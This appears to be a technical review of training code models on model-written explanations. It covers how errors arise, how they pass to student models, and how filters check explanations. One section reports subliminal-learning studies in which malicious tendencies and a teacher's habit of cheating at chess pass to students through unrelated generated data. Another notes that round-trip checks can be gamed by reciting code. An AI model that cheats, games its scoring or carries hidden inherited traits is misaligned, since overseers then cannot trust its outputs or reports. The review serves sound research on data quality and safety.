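Removing names can also make explanations less informative without making them false. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) scored summaries of Python classes from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's average fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without meaningful names, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised a game of Minesweeper when the code had names such as `MinesweeperGame`, but without them it narrated updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since the names carried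 information found nowhere else in the code. GPT-4o lost only about three points on solutions to programming contests, where variables tend to have names like `a` and `n` anyway. GPT-4o was also the judge, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) is a small case study of a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Guzmán Lorenzo gave the model a physics simulation in which "repulsion" had been renamed "attraction" and "damping" renamed "amplification". In readable code, Claude worked out the correct meanings from the mathematics, and false comments had no effect on it. But when asked to restore obfuscated code, which software has deliberately made hard to read, it kept wrong names in all 13 baseline runs, eight on the simulation and five on a path-finding program.

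In 15 of 17 simulation runs, Claude put a correct description of the operation next to a wrong name. Telling it to check every name against the mathematics helped in none of 12 runs, but asking for a fresh implementation reduced the problem to at most one run in five. One person designed, ran and scored these tests on only two programs, so they show that the failure can happen in a strong model but are weak evidence of how often it does.

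Evidence on misleading comments is more limited. *CodeCrash* (2025) used GPT-4o to write false but plausible comments, such as a claim that a variable is useless, and inserted them throughout programs. It then tested whether models could still predict a program's output, which is a different skill from explaining the program.

### Random and recurring errors

Because a model usually picks its words at random, two explanations of the same function can contain different mistakes. Suppose each explanation has an independent 10% chance of containing a certain error. The chance that at least three of five explanations contain it is below 1%. A majority vote would therefore nearly always remove this error, but it can't remove one that the model makes every time.

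Both kinds of error occur. The share of random mistakes depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable words. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. In *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 explained another program's judgments about whether two pieces of code were duplicates. Up to 98% of the explanations were correct, and setting the temperature to zero improved accuracy, which suggests that some of the mistakes came from randomness in word choice.

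The wrong names in the physics simulation recurred in every baseline run at the normal temperature and in all five runs at zero. The repeated mistakes in the 2022 Codex study are weaker evidence of a recurring error, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes near-identical answers likely. Showing that an error recurs on a kind of code requires finding it in different programs that share a feature. The renaming results come closest to this, since misleading names shifted answers in a predictable direction across many unrelated functions.

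A model's confidence doesn't reliably show which explanations are wrong. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, warn that highly confident answers can be wrong and that high confidence can make errors harder to detect. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names can lead models to make more high-confidence errors. A filter that keeps only confident explanations could therefore keep many of the recurring errors.

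### Whether readers notice

The most direct evidence on whether readers notice errors is old and concerns answers to programming questions in general. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Kabir and colleagues that found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, for its thoroughness and fluent style, and they overlooked the misinformation. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since, but its remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot.

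Careful checking is possible but slow. The Java experts who worked for Maharaj and colleagues initially needed 30 minutes or more per summary, often because they had to consult documentation. Their agreement on individual descriptions was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nearly all of them found it hard to judge statements about functions that the excerpt used but didn't define. At half an hour each, a million explanations would take 500,000 hours to check, so developers can check only a small sample of a large training set this way.

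The cues that mislead the model may also mislead a reader. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which misleading landmarks in code gave programmers a false first impression. Someone who checks the explanation of `getJobID` by glancing at the method's name will find that they match.

An accurate explanation, by contrast, can help people find faults in the code. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) judged that a plain-language account of what generated code does could expose 156 of 191 faults in DeepSeek's code and 169 of 203 in Claude Opus's. Typical faults were dropping records that the user wanted to keep, or returning a substitute value instead of reporting an error. These counts don't show how many faults readers actually noticed, and they depend on the account describing what the code really does. An account of what the user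 intended would hide the fault.

### Human comments as the alternative

Generated explanations can be imperfect and still improve on what people write. Leinonen, Denny and colleagues (2023) compared model-written explanations with those written by students in a course of about 1,000. Raters found the model's explanations significantly easier to understand and more accurate as summaries of the code. Students are easy to outperform, however, and most comments in public code come from people who knew the program when they wrote them.

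Those comments can also go out of date when the code changes, and the Llama 3 example shows that a leftover comment can then lead to a new wrong explanation. The matching tests by Shen and colleagues give a rough idea of how well developers' descriptions fit their code. They showed four models real functions with the developers' descriptions and asked whether the two matched. The models rejected between 12% and 43% of these genuine pairs, and every randomly mismatched pair. Some of the descriptions may have been wrong or too short on detail to recognise, but the rejection rate varied too much between models judging the same pairs to serve as an error rate for the comments.

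None of these studies measures how often comments in public code are wrong or outdated, so it is unclear whether replacing a professional developer's comment with a generated one makes a training file more accurate on average. The answer probably differs between short, self-contained functions, which current models describe fairly well, and code whose purpose only its developers know.

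## What a student model learns from generated explanations

Student models learn to reproduce their teachers' explanations, whether true or false, but imperfectly. Some become more accurate than the text they were trained on, while others imitate its style without gaining the teacher's ability.

### The training objective

Let c be a piece of code and e an explanation that the teacher wrote for it. Training minimises

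−E[log P_student(e | c)],

where E is the average over the training set.

For a single piece of code, the average splits into two parts:

−Σ P_teacher(e | c) log P_student(e | c) = H + D.

H is the entropy of the teacher's explanations, which measures how much they vary. The student can't affect it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible student under this objective copies the teacher exactly, including its errors.

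Suppose the teacher explains the faulty `median` function many times, writing "returns the median" in 60% of its answers and the same correct description in the other 40%. A student that copies those proportions has a loss of about 0.67, while one that gives the correct description 99% of the time has a loss of about 2.77. Further training would push the second student back towards the error.

### Scattered and repeated errors

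A student that has learned the teacher's probabilities can still avoid many of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher explains a certain function correctly 70% of the time and makes each of three different errors 10% of the time. A student that copies these probabilities exactly will be right every time if the developer has it always give its most likely answer, even though 30% of its training examples were wrong. The teacher would also be right every time under that setting, so the student is more accurate than the text it learned from but no more accurate than its teacher can be.

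The same setting makes a repeated error worse. If the teacher is right 40% of the time and makes the same error the other 60%, a student that always gives its most likely answer will always be wrong. If the teacher makes the error every time, the student has no correct answer to choose.

An error can be the most likely explanation even when the teacher is usually right, because a correct explanation can be worded in many ways. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, split evenly over seven wordings, and otherwise makes the same error in the same words, the error has a probability of 30% and each correct version has 10%. Models choose one token at a time, so correct versions that begin alike combine their probability on the shared opening, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

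Many training sets hold only one explanation per piece of code, so errors can average out only across similar functions. For example, a training set might contain a thousand functions in which later entries overwrite earlier ones. If the teacher misdescribes 300 of them for unrelated reasons, the student can still learn the usual pattern from the other 700. But if those 300 are the functions with "first" in their names, the student can learn to base its descriptions on the name instead of the code.

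Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, measured how recurring flaws in training data pass into a model, though they used code from public repositories rather than generated explanations. They fine-tuned a small DeepSeek model on 4.4 million Python functions paired with descriptions. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns, flagged 4.98% of those functions, many of them for security weaknesses. It also flagged 5.85% of the 551,641 functions that the trained model wrote. When Improta and colleagues removed the flagged functions and those with syntax errors from the training data and trained the model again, the flagged share of its output fell to 2.16%, and its code was about as correct as before.

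Syntax errors fell only slightly, from 7.13% to 6.68% of the output, so some faults must come from something other than the fine-tuning data. The larger drop is good evidence that a student model reproduces recurring flaws in its training data. That drop depended on a tool that could find the flaws automatically, but false sentences about code usually have no pattern that such a tool could search for.

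### Summaries distilled from GPT-3.5

The most direct test with explanations, Su and McMillan's *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest because its models are obsolete. Su and McMillan wanted a small model that programmers could run themselves, without sending private code to another company. They had GPT-3.5 write a one-sentence description of each of 2.15 million Java methods. About 170,000 of these methods also had summaries by human programmers, which allowed a direct comparison.

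Su and McMillan first checked whether GPT-3.5 was a good enough teacher. Fifteen programmers each compared GPT-3.5's summaries with human ones for 30 methods, 450 in all. They preferred GPT-3.5's summary 80% of the time and the human one 18% of the time. They judged 90% of GPT-3.5's summaries accurate, compared with 74% of the human ones. Five other programmers rated 150 of the methods again and preferred GPT-3.5's summaries by 79% to 19%, but they made the same choice as the first rater on only 70% of the methods.

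GPT-3.5's summaries averaged 18.4 words, while the human-written ones averaged 8.3. The raters saw only the method, so they couldn't check anything a human author knew from the rest of the program. Both factors could have raised GPT-3.5's ratings even if its summaries were no more accurate.

Su and McMillan then trained students on the same 170,000 methods, using either the human summaries or GPT-3.5's. Raters preferred the GPT-trained student's summaries 71% to 24%. However, the two students' average accuracy ratings, 2.99 and 2.86 on a four-point scale, did not differ significantly (p = 0.109), and neither did their ratings for completeness or concision. Su and McMillan describe the GPT-trained student's summaries as more complete, but in their table the average completeness rating is slightly better for the human-trained student.

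Su and McMillan attribute this to the coarse rating scale, which misses differences that show up when people choose between two summaries. The raters may also have preferred fuller summaries whether or not the extra detail was true. One of the paper's examples fits this second explanation. It is a method that runs a simulation up to a requested end time and throws an exception if that time has already passed. The student trained on human summaries produced "simulate the simulation", which is useless but not false. The GPT-trained student mentioned the exception but gave the wrong condition for it, "if the requested time is not found". GPT-3.5's own summary had the condition roughly right. In this case the student had learned to mention exceptions, but not how to work out when this one occurs.

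Su and McMillan compared students of different sizes using two automatic scores. METEOR compares the words of two texts, and USE compares numerical representations of their meaning. Both scores used GPT-3.5's summary as the reference, so a higher score meant only that a student's summaries were more like GPT-3.5's.

When the training set grew from 170,000 examples to 2.15 million, the METEOR score of a student with 350 million parameters rose from 40.7 to 44.8. The smallest student, with 38 million parameters, imitated its teacher less closely when trained on the larger set. Its METEOR score fell from 33.9 to 32.1, and its USE score also fell. Su and McMillan suggest that a model too small for its training set may learn trivial features of the data.

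In a final comparison, raters preferred GPT-3.5 to the student with 350 million parameters by only 52% to 46%, with no significant difference in accuracy. The small student came close to its teacher on this one task, as judged by people who spent two or three minutes on each method.

### Adding summaries by experts

A year later, Su, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Context-aware Code Summary Generation*, tried to train a student of the same size to explain why a method exists as well as what it does. They trained it first on 170,000 descriptions by Google's Gemini, then on 236 summaries that six programmers wrote of 40 methods after reading the surrounding projects.

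The student overfitted to this tiny set and often repeated phrases from it, whatever code it was given. After the usual remedies failed, Su and colleagues eventually froze about a quarter of the model's main layers, along with the layers that represent individual tokens, so that the last round of training couldn't change them. They chose this arrangement by trial and error and judged the results by eye.

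Raters preferred the finished student's summaries to the experts' about 215 times and the reverse about 185 times, and the average ratings were identical. For this test, Su and colleagues retrained the student for each method, leaving out the expert summaries of that method. They didn't do this when comparing the student with Gemini, so the student had already trained on expert summaries of all 40 test methods, which makes its win over Gemini weak evidence. None of the comparisons included the student as it was before it trained on expert summaries, so the experiment can't show how much those summaries helped.

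### Style without ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed that raters can easily mistake a teacher's style for its ability. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly to general questions. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

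The student models learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. Before training, the base model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the student's. In one example, the student copied the format of ChatGPT's answer, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but got the technical content wrong. Gudibande and colleagues left coding questions out of the human ratings because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably.

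Narrow imitation worked much better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on the general answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10. Training instead on 6,000 similar questions and answers written by ChatGPT raised it to 22, and raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. ChatGPT scored 31.

Later results for code fit this distinction and weaken the paper's broader pessimism. Wei and colleagues' student gained more than 20 points on HumanEval after training on problems and solutions written by ChatGPT. Their data was all about programming, and their base model could already write code. Su and McMillan cite the 2023 findings as a reason to train a small model on summaries alone. In *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained students with 5% of their teacher's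 parameters. The students kept up to 98% of the teacher's performance on tasks such as spotting defective code, but those tasks have a short, fixed set of answers and involve no explanations.

A student can also inherit its teacher's style in ways that are hard to notice. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. Shared phrases were an unreliable clue, but students reproduced their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech. A developer who searches for copied phrases could therefore miss a strong resemblance.

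### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through unrelated text. They named this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers give the teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, by fine-tuning it or adding a standing instruction. The teacher then writes number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers filter out anything that hints at the trait and train a student on the rest. They train a control student on text from the same model without the trait.

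Cloud and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls. The students named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Malicious tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers. Traits passed through generated code as well, where the strength of the effect varied by trait.

The closest experiment to training on generated explanations used paraphrases. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on topics such as software updates and microscopes. A judge model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. After training on 10,000 paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher, the same model chose dolphins 19 points more often than a control trained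 on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The gain was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for two other animals, while owls showed no significant effect. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still produced a gain of 18 points. These results suggest that even an accurate explanation of code could carry a trait of the model that wrote it.

Why would this happen? *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric argument. Let θ₀ be the parameters that teacher and student both start from. Giving the teacher its trait moves it to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is the distance. Training on the teacher's text moves the student by δ. The square of its distance from the teacher then changes by

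|δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

If δ · Δ is even slightly positive, a small enough step along δ brings the student closer to the teacher. That step also strengthens the trait, even though no training example mentions it.

The argument assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point, because a direction in one model's parameters has no fixed meaning in another's. Most experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer from OLMo to Qwen or from Qwen to OLMo.

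However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) detected some transfer even between small models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or design. This transfer was usually far weaker. Among students that showed the trait more strongly than every control, the median gain was 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when the models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order.

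Developers of code models often meet this condition. Song and colleagues generated comments with a model derived from CodeLlama-7B, and one of the students trained on those comments also came from CodeLlama-7B. In Wu and colleagues' method, teacher and student always start from the same base model. Neither group tested for hidden traits.

The strength of the effect is still in dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instruction. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instruction used in training but only 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get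 transfer when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen but saw almost none in Ministral 8B.

Useful skills and harmful tendencies can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer ordinary requests unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. In another test, the teacher tended strongly to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained only on number sequences it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

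Small trials may miss traits that a student model picks up from its teacher. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on number sequences generated by teachers that each preferred one of 16 animals. The teacher's animal stood out above every alternative in only two of the 16 cases with 1,000 examples, but in 14 with 40,000. Collections of generated text about code now run to tens of millions of examples, although they aren't designed to carry a single trait.

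### Comparison groups

When a student model improves after training on explanations, the cause could be the explanations' content, their style or the code that came with them. Separating these causes requires training several copies of the same model on the same code, with different text attached for each copy.

| Text attached to the code | What it would mean if this student did just as well |
|---|---|
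| None | The explanations added nothing to the code |
| Human explanations | The gain doesn't depend on the teacher |
| The teacher's explanations, shuffled between programs | The gain comes from style or vocabulary |
| Deliberately wrong explanations in the teacher's style | The test doesn't reward accurate explanations |
| A second teacher's explanations | The gain isn't peculiar to one teacher |

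Song and colleagues trained student models on code with and without generated comments, and Su and McMillan compared generated summaries with human ones. Wei and colleagues tried a second teacher, but both its code and its descriptions differed from the first teacher's. None of these three comparisons tests whether the explanations had to be true.

*Explain-then-Translate* (2023) comes closer, though it put the explanations in a prompt instead of using them for training. Models translated Python programs into other languages using explanations that the researchers sometimes reordered, cut or replaced. Irrelevant explanations did limited harm, but convincing and misleading ones made the translations worse, so the models were evidently using the content. These results don't show what the models would learn from training on the same text, where the explanation is the answer to reproduce.

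Dong and colleagues also used numbers instead of explanations, but their experiment is a useful analogy for training on explanations. Their teacher model had learned to solve school mathematics problems, and students trained on its number sequences got better at mathematics as the amount of data grew. Control students trained on shuffled sequences, or on sequences that matched only the format, improved less.

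Shuffled text still carries traces of the teacher. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. In one family of models, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. Shuffled explanations would likewise keep the teacher's vocabulary and sentence structure, so a student trained on them could still learn to sound like the teacher. This makes the shuffled group a good measure of how much of a gain is style.

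The wrong explanations need to differ from the right ones as little as possible. For the `latest` function, which keeps the last event for each `id`, the researchers could change only the word "last" to "first". They could then ask each student which event the function returns and check the students' answers against the code's output.

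## Checking explanations before they are used for training

An explanation such as "returns the median" cannot be run as code, so automatic checks test something that usually accompanies a true explanation, such as a working bug fix or a correctly predicted output. A model can also grade its own explanations, but these self-checks can weaken over repeated rounds of training.

The value of a check depends heavily on how many false explanations get through. Let p be the share of explanations that are true before filtering, a the share of true explanations that pass, and b the share of false ones that pass. After filtering, the share of true explanations is

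pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 80% of the explanations are true before a check, and 90% of the true ones pass it. If half of the false ones also pass, the share of true explanations rises only to about 88%. If a tenth of them pass, it rises to about 97%. The developer sees only the total number that pass, which doesn't reveal what share of the false ones passed. The false explanations that remain may also resemble each other, since they share flaws the check can't detect, and a student model learns repeated errors more readily than scattered ones.

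### Fixing the bug

If a model explains a bug and then fixes it, the working fix suggests that the explanation was right. In *LEDEX* (2024), Jiang, Li and colleagues used this idea to build a training set. They had two open models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, attempt about 12,000 programming problems, and collected 40,780 programs that failed at least one test. They gave GPT-3.5 each problem with the failing program and the error, and had it explain what was wrong and write a corrected version. If the corrected program passed every test, they kept it and counted the explanation as correct too. This left 13,735 explanations with their fixes.

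The check removes explanations that lead to a broken fix, as a wrong diagnosis often does. But a model can also fix a program without relying on its own diagnosis. Suppose a test expects `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` to return 2.5, and the faulty function from the earlier example returns 3. A model explains that the function never sorts its input, then writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
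    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The new function is correct, so the explanation enters the training data. But the explanation is false, because the original function did sort its input. The model got the new function right by writing a standard median function from scratch.

GPT-3.5 repaired 26.2% of failing MBPP programs when it wrote the fix directly and 28.9% when it explained the bug first. On HumanEval, the rates were 32.3% and 33.3%. Because the model repaired nearly as many programs without explaining the bug, a working fix is fairly weak evidence that the explanation before it was right.

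In *SemCoder*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) kept model-written debugging explanations only if they led to a correct patch. When they reviewed these explanations by hand, they found that some still rested on wrong assumptions about the code. They call these flaws occasional but give no rate, and they suspect that the flaws explain why the data did little for models that already reasoned well. After fine-tuning on the data, one weaker model rose from 65.2% to 78.8% on HumanEval when allowed to debug its own programs, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 76.8%.

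The check also discards true explanations whose fixes fail. Jiang and colleagues recognised this and, in a later round of reinforcement learning, scored explanations separately from fixes. Another model represents each explanation's meaning numerically, and the score depends on how close that representation is to those of explanations that came with working fixes. This rewards similarity to accepted explanations, even if those were false. Changing "last" to "first" in a statement about which event a function keeps reverses its meaning but may barely change the score.

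Training on the filtered data made the models better at repair. When writing fixes directly, CodeLlama-7B gained 14.4 points on MBPP and HumanEval combined after training on GPT-3.5's data, and 8.3 points after training on data it had generated itself. Jiang and colleagues measured both gains against the same model without this training, so neither gain isolates the filter's effect. That would require a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered explanations and fixes.

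They also had GPT-4 and human developers rate explanations of 50 incorrect programs from 1 to 5.

| Rater | StarCoder before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.90 | 2.92 | 3.18 | 3.60 |
| Developers | 1.73 | 2.60 | 2.76 | 3.21 |

GPT-4 and the developers ranked the models in the same order, though GPT-4 gave higher ratings every time and judge models have other biases too. The training clearly helped StarCoder, which started very low. On the developers' scale, a 3 describes an explanation that is about half wrong or gives only very vague hints, so even the teacher's explanations were mediocre. The explanations that passed the filter may have been better, but the ratings don't cover them.

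### Rebuilding the code

In a *round-trip check*, a model rebuilds the code from its explanation, and tests show whether the rebuilt code behaves like the original. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, developed a version for comparing models, but a developer could use the same steps to filter training data:

1. Choose a stretch of code that existing tests cover.
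2. Have a model describe it in at most 128 characters.
3. Delete the code and put the description in its place, as a comment saying what remains to be done.
4. Have a model write the missing code.
5. Run the tests.

Allamanis and colleagues drew three descriptions of each stretch, had the same model rebuild the code once from each, and averaged the results.

Rebuilding code from its explanation and testing the result catches false descriptions that change what the rebuilt code does. If a model wrongly says that the `latest` function keeps the first event for each `id`, the rebuilt version will probably keep the first, and a test with two events that share an `id` will fail. The check can also catch an important omission, if the model that rebuilds the code doesn't guess the missing part.

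A line-by-line transcription easily passes a check that regenerates the code from its explanation. For example, a faulty `median` function might be explained as "Call xs.sort(), then return xs[len(xs) // 2]." Any competent model can turn this back into the original code. The explanation is accurate, but it omits that the result is wrong for many lists of even length. A student model trained on such explanations would learn to transcribe code into English.

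Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could earn a perfect score by reciting the code. They consider this unlikely with ordinary training but warn that it "can arise naturally" if developers train a model on the score. Their length limit helps only with longer code. The transcription above takes 45 characters, and some of the stretches of code they tested were as short as 32. A tighter limit would stop more transcriptions but leave less room to describe edge cases and side effects.

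False explanations can pass as well. Suppose a model describes the faulty function as "returns the median" and then has to write a function from that description. If it habitually writes the short version that ignores lists of even length, it will reproduce the original, and the false explanation will pass the check. Allamanis and colleagues used the same model in both directions because a second model might misinterpret the first one's descriptions, which would make it harder to compare models. Someone filtering training data has more reason to use a different model, since it is less likely to share the first one's mistakes.

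A model can also rebuild a function from the surrounding code without relying on the explanation. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with the words "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting pass rate from the pass rate with the description. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro rebuilt 34.8% of HumanEval functions from its own descriptions and about 15% from the placeholder. Descriptions by PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, gave no benefit. A filter needs the same control for each piece of code, because a successful rebuild is not evidence for the explanation if the model can write the function without it.

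Many true explanations would fail a check that requires a model to rebuild the code from them. DeepSeek-Coder 33B solved 75.6% of HumanEval problems from the original descriptions but rebuilt only 40.2% of the functions from its own descriptions. The original descriptions include examples of inputs and outputs, which partly explains the gap. The model may also fail to rebuild a function from a correct explanation. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tests round trips between a program's inputs and outputs without any explanations. Models lost information and invented details in these tests even after fine-tuning.

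Across seven models, round-trip scores on HumanEval had a correlation of 0.96 with ordinary pass@1 scores. The check is therefore a reasonable measure of a model's overall ability, but it doesn't establish that a particular explanation is true. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) similarly warns that round trips aren't always a reliable sign of a correct translation. Its method compares an English statement with its formal version clause by clause, in both directions. A similar comparison for explanations might expose an invented purpose, which wouldn't show up in the rebuilt code, but a model would probably have to do the comparing.

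### Predicting the output

Ding and colleagues' main method ties each explanation to a particular run of a program. They gave GPT-4o-mini a short Python program and an input, and had it describe the run step by step and predict the output. They then ran the program and kept the explanation if the prediction was right. The model also reasoned backwards from an output to an input that could have produced it. This gave them 29,945 forward and 31,022 backward explanations.

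Running the code can expose many errors that a plausible summary hides. If a model's explanation is that `latest` keeps the first of two events with the same `id`, the model will predict the wrong list. But the explanation "returns the median" will match the faulty function's output on any list of odd length. Ding and colleagues generated extra inputs, which on average reached 96% of the lines and 93% of the branches in their programs. The faulty function has no branches, and a single list of any length runs all of its lines, so full coverage wouldn't guarantee a test on a list of even length.

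An explanation can also pass by chance when there are few possible outputs. If a function returns only true or false, a model that guesses will be right about half the time. If a developer draws five explanations and keeps any that end in the right answer, the chance that at least one guess passes is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Checking each explanation on several inputs would make this much less likely.

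When Ding and colleagues reviewed the accepted explanations, they again found some with flawed steps but correct outputs. They also trained the same small DeepSeek model on execution records, which list the real values of variables and so can't contain this kind of error. One record format came from NExT, Ni and colleagues' method for training models to explain bugs with the help of such records. The table shows the results on CRUXEval, a benchmark in which models predict the outputs of short functions or find inputs that produce a given output.

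| Training text | Finding an input | Predicting the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 41.2% |
| Execution records in NExT's format | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Shortened execution records | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| Model-written explanations | 61.8% | 63.5% |

Explanations with occasional errors were better training material than the error-free text, except for debugging, where the two worked about equally well. Ding and colleagues think the explanations helped because they connect the steps and leave out irrelevant values. A higher benchmark score after training is therefore poor evidence that the explanations were true, even if the benchmark tests execution directly.

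These gains haven't held up well on a stronger base model. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on the SemCoder data and on data from CodeI/O, a 2025 method that also uses real runs to check a teacher's reasoning. The original model averaged 60.8% across seven measures of execution reasoning, compared with 63.2% after training on SemCoder and 60.1% after training on CodeI/O. The difficulty of the data may partly explain this. The original Qwen model could already solve about 70% of a sample from SemCoder, while even a much larger reasoning model failed on about half of a sample from CodeI/O.

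Tang and colleagues warn that student models may overfit to the teacher's wording, since fine-tuning doesn't check the intermediate steps. They instead take questions from a real run of the code, such as which statement comes next or what value a variable now has, and reward the model for correct answers. In their main experiment, the reward adds a score for whether the final output is right to the share of up to ten such questions that the model answers correctly, with each part between 0 and 1. A model that gets the output and four of ten questions right earns 1.4 out of 2.

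Tang and colleagues directly compared checking outputs with checking steps. They trained one version of the Qwen model on teacher explanations that ended in correct answers, then rewarded it only for correct inputs and outputs. Its accuracy at predicting outputs on one benchmark rose from 60.3% to 82.3%, but its accuracy at following the path of execution rose only from 49.7% to 51.4%. When they also rewarded the steps, path accuracy reached 73.0%, while output accuracy was almost the same at 83.2%. A model can evidently learn to give right answers without getting much better at describing how the program reaches them.

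Some of the gain in path accuracy must come from practice, because the training questions resemble the test questions. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only answers about variables, path accuracy was just 54.6%. The method also checks only short answers to specific questions, so it does not penalize a false sentence elsewhere in the model's reasoning. Still, the result is evidence against filters that check only the final answer. Methods such as CodeReasoner still use these filters. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CodeReasoner as giving full marks for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

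### Starting from a record of the run

Other methods run the code first and have a model write the explanation from a record of the run. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a debugging tool to record each line as it runs, along with function calls and changes to variables, and a model then turns the record into prose. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) draws part of its data from programming contests. A model extracts clean functions with sample inputs and outputs, and the pipeline runs each function and keeps it only if the result matches the extracted output.

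A full record of a program's run can be very long, since a loop may repeat thousands of times. *The Imitation Game* (2026) avoids this by having a model add print statements at a few informative points, such as after a sorting step, in programs that already solve their problem. The model is not allowed to change any existing line. The program then runs, and the printed values become the basis for a written chain of reasoning.

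These methods prevent errors about what happened during the run, as long as the model copies the values correctly, but the model can still misinterpret those values. A record of the faulty `median` function would show the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and the result 3, and a model could report both correctly, then wrongly add that 3 is the median. The check on sample outputs in the contest data wouldn't catch this error, because it tests the code before the explanation exists. A record also covers only one input, so any general statement about the function goes beyond what the record shows.

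### Explanations written as executable properties

A more demanding approach makes the explanation itself executable. Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, do this for bug reports. Their system uses language models to produce three conditions, which specify the inputs that trigger the bug, the faulty state inside the program, and the visible failure. The first and last form a property-based test, which generates many inputs and checks the same property for each. For the `median` function it might look like this:

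```python
@given(lists(integers(0, 100), min_size=2))
def test_median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    assume(len(s) % 2 == 0 and s[m - 1] != s[m])
    assert median(xs) == (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The `assume` line contains the input condition that the list has even length and its two middle values differ. The last line gives the correct result, so the bug shows up as a failure there. If the explanation is right, the faulty function fails on every list that meets the input condition, and a repaired one passes. A vague or false explanation such as "fails on long lists" would fail this check, because the function works on long lists of odd length.

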